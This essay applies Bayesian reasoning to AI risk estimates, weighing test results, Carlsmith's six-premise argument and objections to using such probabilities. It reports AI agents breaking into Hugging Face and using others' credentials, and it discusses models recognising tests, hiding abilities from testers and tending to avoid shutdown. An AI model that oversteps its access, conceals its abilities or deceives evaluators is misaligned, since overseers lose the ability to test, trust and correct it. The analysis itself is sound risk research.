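How far ten negative results should lower the estimate depends on whether the tests are independent. Suppose the starting estimate is 50% and each result has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. If the tests are independent, the estimate should fall to about one in a million. If they are really one test with different wording, it should fall only to 20%, the same as after a single negative result.

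Barrett and colleagues counted Google DeepMind's eleven tasks as about three distinct tests, because they found that nine follow the same pattern as "Max Tokens", in which the model must realise that it can't finish unless it changes a settings file. In the other two, it must repair a broken tool or find information in logs. For an imaginary model that failed everything, three independent likelihood ratios of 1/4 would give a credence of 1.5%, while eleven would give about one in four million. Even 1.5% is probably too low, because a model that is bad at using tools could fail all three kinds of test.

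The correct method uses the probability of each new result given the earlier ones. If an aware system has failed one settings-file task, whatever caused the failure will probably affect the next one too, so the system might have a 90% chance of failing again. For an unaware system, the chance might be 95%. The second failure then has a likelihood ratio of 90/95, which lowers the credence only from 20% to 19%.

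### What an answer reveals about a plan

When a system plans, it may not use knowledge that it shows in its answers. Suppose a system explains perfectly what a company can do to a supplier that depends on it. This is evidence that the system understands that form of power. But a system that never uses this knowledge in its plans would give the same answer, so the likelihood ratio for whether the system uses it is about 1.

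The starting estimate of 70% came from multiplying a 90% probability that the system understands power by an 80% probability that it uses that understanding in its plans. Good answers can raise the first probability, but even if it reached 100%, the product would be 80%. Someone who multiplied the odds of strategic awareness by 4 for every good answer would soon pass that limit without having learned anything about planning.

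A model's actions can also understate its strategic awareness, because it may consider an option and reject it. In one of Google DeepMind's tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had a calculator that gave wrong answers. It considered fixing the calculator, then reasoned that in environments like this, a later check might require the strange tool. If it left the calculator alone for this reason, it would fail the task because of a guess about the examiner, even though it had noticed the option.

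### The same fact counted twice

Suppose Hana would have put 50% on strategic awareness if she had never heard of the break-in at Hugging Face, and thinks the incident has a likelihood ratio of 3. Her credence should be 75%. But if she already had the incident in mind when she chose her prior, she may start at 75%, multiply the odds by 3 again and arrive at 90%, counting the same incident twice.

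It is easy to count the same evidence twice when it appears in several sources. Phuong and colleagues published a model's test scores, and Barrett and colleagues reviewed the same tests of the same model. The review is a reason to change the likelihood ratio of those scores, but it isn't a second set of results.

### Later results and the 70% estimate

Google DeepMind's conclusions have become less reassuring since Gemini 3 Pro. Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the company reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in machine learning research and misalignment, but said Gemini 3.1 Pro was too inconsistent to qualify. In April 2026, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which lists a capability level for stealth and situational awareness. Six months later, it said in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted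 by Mowshowitz, that it could not rule out that Argon was approaching that level without additional safeguards.

This is only a mild reason to raise an estimate of awareness. A cautious company might say the same about a model well short of the level, and because the level combines stealth with situational awareness, improvement in either could explain the statement. But the statement shows how quickly a negative result can go out of date. Barrett and colleagues note that the safety case covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors, within four months. Meanwhile, developers were working to improve many of the abilities listed as missing in the safety case, because those abilities make products more useful.

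The 70% estimate is for systems on sale at the end of 2027, so the 2025 failures barely affect it. Gemini 3 Pro could easily have failed eight tasks whether or not a system two years newer will be strategically aware. Ratios of 0.9 for those failures and 1.1 for the statement about Argon seem reasonable, and together they leave the estimate at 70%.

The cases of agents breaking rules in real and simulated work deserve more weight. The break-in at Hugging Face and the use of other people's credentials both involved OpenAI's models, so it is safest to treat them as one piece of evidence. Suppose the estimator thinks behavior like this had a 25% chance of appearing by now if at least one public system will be strategically aware by the end of 2027, and a 10% chance if none will. The second figure is as high as 10% because habit might explain some of the behavior, and because among so many agents,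 a few will do something that looks strategic. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, which raises the odds from 7/3 to about 5.8 and the credence from 70% to about 85%.

That number depends on a judgement about the ratio. A reader who thinks habit explains nearly everything might choose 1.5 and get 78%, while one who finds habit implausible might choose 5 and get 92%. With 85% and Clara's error rates, the credence in the sample claim (that at least one system will pass both tests) rises from 65% to 77%.

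### Choosing what to find out next

Some evidence is worth much more effort to gather than the rest. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such evidence about AI risk by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would greatly change that estimate. The events generally had to seem at least 10% likely.

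The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their mind. A question has little value if the event that would greatly change someone's view almost certainly won't happen.

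Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The popular questions were a weak baseline, because people often follow a question for its own sake and not for what it implies about extinction. The estimates also came from only eight forecasters, who made many of them quickly. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, had only 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the most informative popular question.

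An estimator can do a similar calculation for strategic awareness. If *p* is the current credence, a test with two possible results will move it by an average of

Let *p* be the probability, before a test, that AI systems are strategically aware by the time they are deployed. If the test comes back either positive or negative, and a positive is more likely when the claim is true, the result will change *p* by an average of 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (chance of a positive if the claim is true − chance of a positive if it is false), counting increases and decreases alike.

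If the credence starts at 50%, the original test moves it by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percentage points, as above. The table below starts from 85% and uses illustrative chances.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The password experiment suggests understanding, with no hiding | 80% | 20% | 15 points |
| The same, with half of the detectable systems hiding | 40% | 20% | 5 points |
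| A model solves another settings-file task after failing several | 10% | 5% | 1.3 points |
| An agent carries out a detailed and accurate plan to take over a company | 2% | 0.1% | 0.5 points |

The takeover would be the strongest evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20, but it is too unlikely to rely on. Another settings-file task would be easy to run, since Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* lets anyone run all eleven of Google DeepMind's tasks, but it would add little. Because the tasks are public, they may also appear in future models' training data, which would make a positive result less convincing.

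Concealment removes two thirds of the password experiment's value, so preventing it is worth a lot of effort. A developer could start by searching logs of real work for cases that already differ in one important fact, such as whether the agent's own account could open the file. Logs contain fewer clean comparisons than an experiment, but the agent had no test to recognise. Before anyone opens the logs, the estimator should write down how likely each pattern would be if the claim were true and if it were false, because it is easy to believe afterward that the result was expected.

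## Using the number in a risk model and defending it

Anyone estimating the probability of catastrophe has to combine their credence in strategic awareness with several others, then defend the result to people who would have chosen different numbers. In Carlsmith's argument, the last four credences are 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to 9.9%. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 9.9% of the probability someone gives to the first two premises together.

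### What the number does to the total

The table keeps Carlsmith's last four credences and changes only the joint probability of the first two.

| Source of the first two credences | Joint probability | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, the lowest of the reviewers | 8% | 0.8% |
| Thorstad | 15% | 1.5% |
| Carlsmith | 52% | 5.1% |
| Kokotajlo | 69% | 6.8% |
| Soares, the highest of the reviewers | 85% | 8.4% |
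| Certainty | 100% | 9.9% |

Low probabilities for the first two premises can reduce the total to almost nothing, but raising both to 100% would not quite double it. Some later premises have more influence. For example, replacing Carlsmith's 40% for a permanent loss of human power with the superforecasters' 5% would cut his total from 5.1% to 0.6%.

In 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the premises. By the same arithmetic, the combined probability of the first two premises would have had to rise from 52% to more than 81% to explain the change alone, even if two percentage points of the new estimate cover cases outside the six premises. He had probably become more pessimistic about at least one later premise too.

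Strategic awareness is only part of the first two premises, so a change in it usually matters even less. Suppose Ines accepts Carlsmith's figures and splits his 52% for those premises into 80% for awareness and 65% for everything else. She wants to use the updated estimate of 85%, but that figure is for systems on public sale at the end of 2027, and Carlsmith's deadline is 2070. If no public system is aware by the end of 2027, she thinks there is still an 80% chance that aware systems will be feasible by 2070. Her figure for 2070 is therefore 85% + 15% × 80% = 97%. This raises the joint probability of the first two premises to 65% × 97% = 63%, and her total to 6.2%.

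If Ines had multiplied Carlsmith's total by 85%, she would have got 4.4%. Her estimate of the risk would have fallen even though she had become more confident in one of its conditions. Carlsmith's 52% already includes some doubt about awareness, so she would have counted that doubt twice.

Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, doubts that strategic awareness matters much to the estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he writes that the AIs likely to kill us are likely to be strategically aware anyway. Carlsmith replied that the property is crucial to the argument that systems would seek power. Both can be right, because a condition can be necessary for a risk but so likely to be met that it barely changes the estimate, as oxygen is for a warehouse fire.

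### Why the other credences may need to change

Carlsmith's last four credences are already conditional on APS systems being feasible and on people having strong incentives to build them, so becoming more confident of these conditions is no reason to change those credences. But evidence about awareness often also shows when awareness arises and whether anyone intended it, and this can matter to the later premises.

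Carlsmith's figures contain one such link. He gave a 40% probability that safe systems would be much harder to build if the incentives were strong, and 35% without any assumption about incentives. He thought strong incentives were 80% likely, so these figures imply a probability of only 15% if the incentives were weak (80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%).

If awareness is a by-product of training capable systems, that is a reason to raise the 40%, because a developer can't avoid the dangers of awareness just by not aiming for it. Early awareness also makes tests less trustworthy. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment unless systems deceived their testers, and he wasn't sure how common such deception would be. A system can't deliberately deceive testers without some idea of what they are looking for, so evidence that models often recognise tests weakens one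 of his reasons for choosing 40% rather than a higher number.

Some of the understanding that makes a system strategically aware could also make it easier to build a safe one. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad thinks that systems with this much moral understanding are much less likely to pursue a badly specified goal at any cost. But an answer in a chat is weak evidence about how an agent will behave during a long task, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

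The fourth premise, about trillion-dollar damage, depends on how accurate the system's strategic awareness is. Carlsmith thought smaller accidents would probably come first and give people a chance to respond. A system that understands power badly may make a clumsy attempt to gain it and get caught, but one that understands it well is less likely to try anything that will fail, so it may give no warning. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had only a crude understanding of how people would react, the incident could be a useful early warning.

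Soares expects little from warnings because he thinks few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also points out that the coronavirus pandemic cost about $10 trillion, yet he didn't expect governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example "fairly compelling", but thought people could also learn from the reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He also said he was considering revising his fifth credence, because the scenarios in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may largely be the ones in which people lose control altogether.

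These adjustments can cancel out. If Ines raises the premise about difficulty from 40% to 50%, her total rises from 6.2% to 7.8%. If she also decides that early warnings reduce the probability of trillion-dollar damage from 65% to 50%, her total falls to 6.0%. The total has hardly changed, but she now thinks that the problem is harder and that people will respond to it better.

### The objection to multiplying many premises

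Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages it must pass through, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures then implied a chance of at most 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

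Trump's success doesn't show that 2% was a bad forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The 25% is more suspicious. Yudkowsky, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), thinks Silver probably failed to imagine how his beliefs would change once Trump had passed the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived four stages he was expected to fail is probably stronger than he looked.

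The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose it is 50% likely that AI systems will be good at fooling their testers, and that this affects three later premises.

| Premise, assuming those above it | If systems are good at fooling testers | If they are not | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Unsafe ones cause enormous damage | 80% | 20% | 50% |
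| People permanently lose power | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| All three | 28.8% | 0.4% | 14.6% |

Multiplying the average probabilities of the three premises gives 7%, less than half the correct answer of 14.6%. If the first premise is true, the systems are probably good at fooling testers, which makes the next two premises more likely. Someone who estimates each premise without assuming the earlier ones are true will therefore get a total that is too low.

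People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Soares argues that if they try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* premises, their overall estimate will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. He worries that Carlsmith's 5% reflects this habit more than the evidence. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related argument about models with several layers of protection against catastrophe. Because of how the layers are related, he argues, even someone with no reason to favour any outcome should think catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

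Soares's answers suggest that the effect is real but modest. He gave the three premises of Carlsmith's short version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. These totals should be the same. He was certain of strong incentives, so assuming them should have made no difference, yet his figure for the difficulty of safety fell from 95% to 90%. Any loss of human power on this scale would also do at least a trillion dollars of damage, so treating the damage as a separate premise shouldn't have lowered the total either. Soares took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy. But 8 percentage points is far too little to explain the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%, which comes mostly from their disagreement about AI.

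Carlsmith's main reply is that some claims require many things to be true. The chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, for example, is the product of the probabilities of each event given the earlier ones. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument into the uncertainties it actually contains. When one factor affects several premises, it should become a premise itself. In the table above, that means first asking whether systems will be good at fooling their testers. He also warns that using fewer premises can hide how much a claim requires. Someone who puts 50% directly on "AI will permanently disempower humanity" may not have noticed everything that would have to happen.

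His three-premise version is a weaker reply. It also gives about 5%, but he admits that he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises, so it wasn't an independent check. The unrounded totals are slightly inconsistent, at 4.6% for three premises and 5.1% for six. The three premises are true whenever all six are, so the shorter version can't be less likely. The gap is small enough to come from rounding the credences.

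Carlsmith also restated the argument as a list of ways things could go well, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Soares objects that if any one of six things is enough to save us, moderate probabilities now raise the estimated chance of safety. He thinks a fair comparison would list things that must all go right. For example, humanity might need twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a careful research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of getting all three is 22.5%.

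But this equals the chance of survival only if humanity needs all three, and Carlsmith doubts that it does. If humanity still had a 60% chance of surviving with at least one missing, its overall chance would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 60% = 69%. Treating conditions as necessary when they aren't can make an outcome look less likely than it is, whether that outcome is survival or catastrophe.

Misreading a premise can lead to a wrong estimate even when the arithmetic is right. Carlsmith's fourth premise is about *some* deployed systems, but it is easy to picture one typical developer instead. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of deploying only safe systems, there is about a 35% chance that all ten will, and a 65% chance that at least one will deploy an unsafe system. Someone picturing one developer might answer 10% instead of 65%.

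Carlsmith also calls his total a lower bound, because AI could cause this kind of catastrophe without all six premises being true. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity or deploy one by accident. He told Soares that he didn't think such cases made up anything close to half of the risk. If they made up a third of it, his estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%. The total is a lower bound only if the six credences are right, so calling it one doesn't answer the objection that he set them too low or too high.

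### A point, a range and a distribution

Carlsmith gets his range of about 1% to 40% by using low or high figures for the premises. For either end to be correct, his main estimates for several premises would have to be wrong in the same direction. That would be surprising if his errors were independent, but much less so if they had a common cause, such as overestimating how well companies cooperate.

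A distribution also shows how likely different values are. Carlsmith tried drawing the premises' probabilities at random from ranges, which narrowed the range of totals somewhat, but he noted that this missed some correlations. For example, Soares gave a higher probability than Carlsmith for all six premises, and the average of their own totals is 37%. If a program picks one of their two answers at random for each premise, its totals average 23%, because it mixes Soares's high answers with Carlsmith's low ones.

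Distributions are also easy to misread. Suppose the right probability for each of six premises is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, independently of the others. The product of the six averages 1.6%, but its median is only 0.4%, because a few combinations with very high products pull the average up. Someone who must act before learning more should use the average, even though the risk is probably below 1%. Similarly, most people wouldn't eat from a basket of mushrooms with a 10% chance of being poisonous, even though it is probably safe.

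It isn't obvious what it means to assign a probability to your own credence. Carlsmith dislikes statements like "I'm 50% confident that my credence is above 80%" and suggests interpreting them as predictions about what the person would believe after thinking for longer. On that reading, a wide distribution means that more thought or evidence could easily change the estimate.

Some philosophers think a person with weak evidence shouldn't have a single credence. They would represent the person's belief by an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities, such as everything from 78% to 92%, without treating any as the best. This fits Grossi's distinction between risk and uncertainty. As the words are usually used, a roulette player faces risk, because the odds are known, while someone betting on a new technology faces uncertainty.

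To see how each approach affects a decision, suppose Jonas can buy software that monitors a company's AI system. He expects an unmonitored system to cause $10 million of damage if it is strategically aware and none if it isn't. Monitoring would prevent all the damage. The software is therefore worth buying at $6 million if his credence in awareness is above 60%, and at $9 million if it is above 90%.

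| How Jonas states his belief | Monitoring costs $6 million | Monitoring costs $9 million |
|---|---|---|
| A point: 85% | Pay | Don't pay |
| A distribution that averages 85% | Pay | Don't pay, but consider getting more evidence first |
| An imprecise credence: 78% to 92% | Pay | No verdict without another rule |

With the imprecise credence, Jonas could follow a cautious rule and choose the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. Without monitoring, that loss is 92% of $10 million, or $9.2 million, so he should pay the $9 million. But under this rule the most pessimistic number in the set determines the choice, however little evidence supports it. Someone who applied the rule to Carlsmith's range would act as if the risk were 40%.

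For most purposes, it is best to give a point estimate and show how it depends on the most disputable input. For the 85% estimate, that input is the likelihood ratio for agents breaking rules, and other reasonable values of the ratio gave estimates from 78% to 92%. At a price of $6 million, people don't need to agree on the ratio.

### Objections to using such numbers at all

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that forecasting such risks can be a worthwhile academic activity and that the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but it objects to using them in public policy. It argues that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts the release of open AI models, whose weights anyone can download, it asks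 people who would benefit from them to make a sacrifice because of a speculative risk, and it owes those people an explanation.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his numbers are rough, that readers should hold them "very lightly", and that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. He gives numbers anyway because phrases like "significant risk" communicate even less and are harder to disagree with. He also argues that our actions are often bets on the future, whether or not we make an explicit forecast. For example, a government that allows every open release is acting on a view about the risk.

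This is a good reason for a government to estimate the risk, but it doesn't meet the demand for an explanation. A government that says "We are 85% confident" would also have to give the evidence and likelihood ratios behind that number, because a company can examine those and show that one of them is wrong. A government can also favour measures that don't depend much on the exact number. Requiring developers to report break-ins by their agents might make sense whether the probability is 20% or 90%, while a ban on open models might make sense only near the top of that range.

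Another objection is that the people who make these estimates aren't a fair sample. Carlsmith says this of himself. He talked about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, whom he describes as heavily selected for being concerned about it. He had also chosen to write about the risk and to work for an organisation that funds efforts to reduce it. He expected this to distort his thinking in ways he could correct only roughly.

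The objection is serious for his overall estimate but much weaker for strategic awareness. The superforecasters put the overall risk lower than he did, yet gave higher probabilities to both premises that include strategic awareness, so concern about AI probably isn't why people expect aware systems. Bias in the later premises is harder to remove. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration suggests that talking to people who disagree may not help much.

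Carlsmith admits a third doubt, that his whole story feels like "a very specific way things could go". He suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. This is a good reason to be cautious about a story that needs all six premises to be true, but a weaker reason to doubt that at least one public AI system will be strategically aware. Many different companies, training methods and products could produce such a system. The future could also differ from Carlsmith's story and be just as bad for people.

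Thorstad argues that defenders of the power-seeking argument sometimes support an easier claim than the one they need, a move he calls premise shifting. His main example is a mathematical result by Turner and colleagues. In a simple version, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it no further choices, or enter one of two rooms, where it has more. If we swap the agent's rewards between the possible outcomes, more of the resulting arrangements favour entering a room than shutting down. Thorstad replies that wanting to stay switched on is very different from wanting to disempower humanity.

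He also argues that counting options is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Suppose a programmer replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland offers enough options, the same theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there, so developers could make agents harmless by telling them about it. A defender could reply that a clever agent would notice that all of Dreamland's states are much the same. But in that case the number of options isn't what matters, and the original result is little evidence that a clever agent would avoid shutdown.

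An estimate of strategic awareness doesn't rely on this theorem, but a writer can shift premises just as easily when making one. They might show that models recognise tests, conclude that the models understand power, and then write as if the models wanted power, when each step needs its own evidence.

Thorstad adds that the great concern about AI in public policy should have a correspondingly strong argument behind it. He is right if he means that each premise needs support in proportion to how much depends on it, and a precise-looking credence doesn't provide that support. But requiring the argument to show that catastrophe is likely would be asking too much, because people reasonably insure their houses against fires that probably won't happen.

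### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can check most of these points without an opinion about AI. The table applies eight questions to Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about 5%.

| Question | Answer for Carlsmith's 5% |
|---|---|
| Could someone later tell whether each premise was true? | Partly. He gives a date and an amount of damage, but "strong incentives" and "much harder" are vague. |
| Does strategic awareness have its own credence? | No. The first two premises combine it with other conditions. |
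| Does each credence assume that the earlier premises are true? | Yes, though he later considered linking the fourth and fifth more closely. |
| Does dividing the argument differently give a similar total? | Yes, but the same person made both estimates, and the shorter version came out slightly too low. |
| Does he account for catastrophes outside the premises? | Yes. He calls the total a lower bound and suggests adding a point or two. |
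| Does he show how much the total depends on the inputs? | Yes. It ranges from about 1% to about 40%. |
| Does he say what might have biased him? | Yes. He mentions his friends, his colleagues and his choice of work. |
| When the estimate changed, did he say which premise had changed? | No. The 2022 note gives only a new total. |

A reviewer of this estimate should ask Carlsmith for a separate credence in strategic awareness and for the six credences behind his figure of more than 10%. Readers could then tell how much of the increase came from awareness and whether tests of current models justify it.
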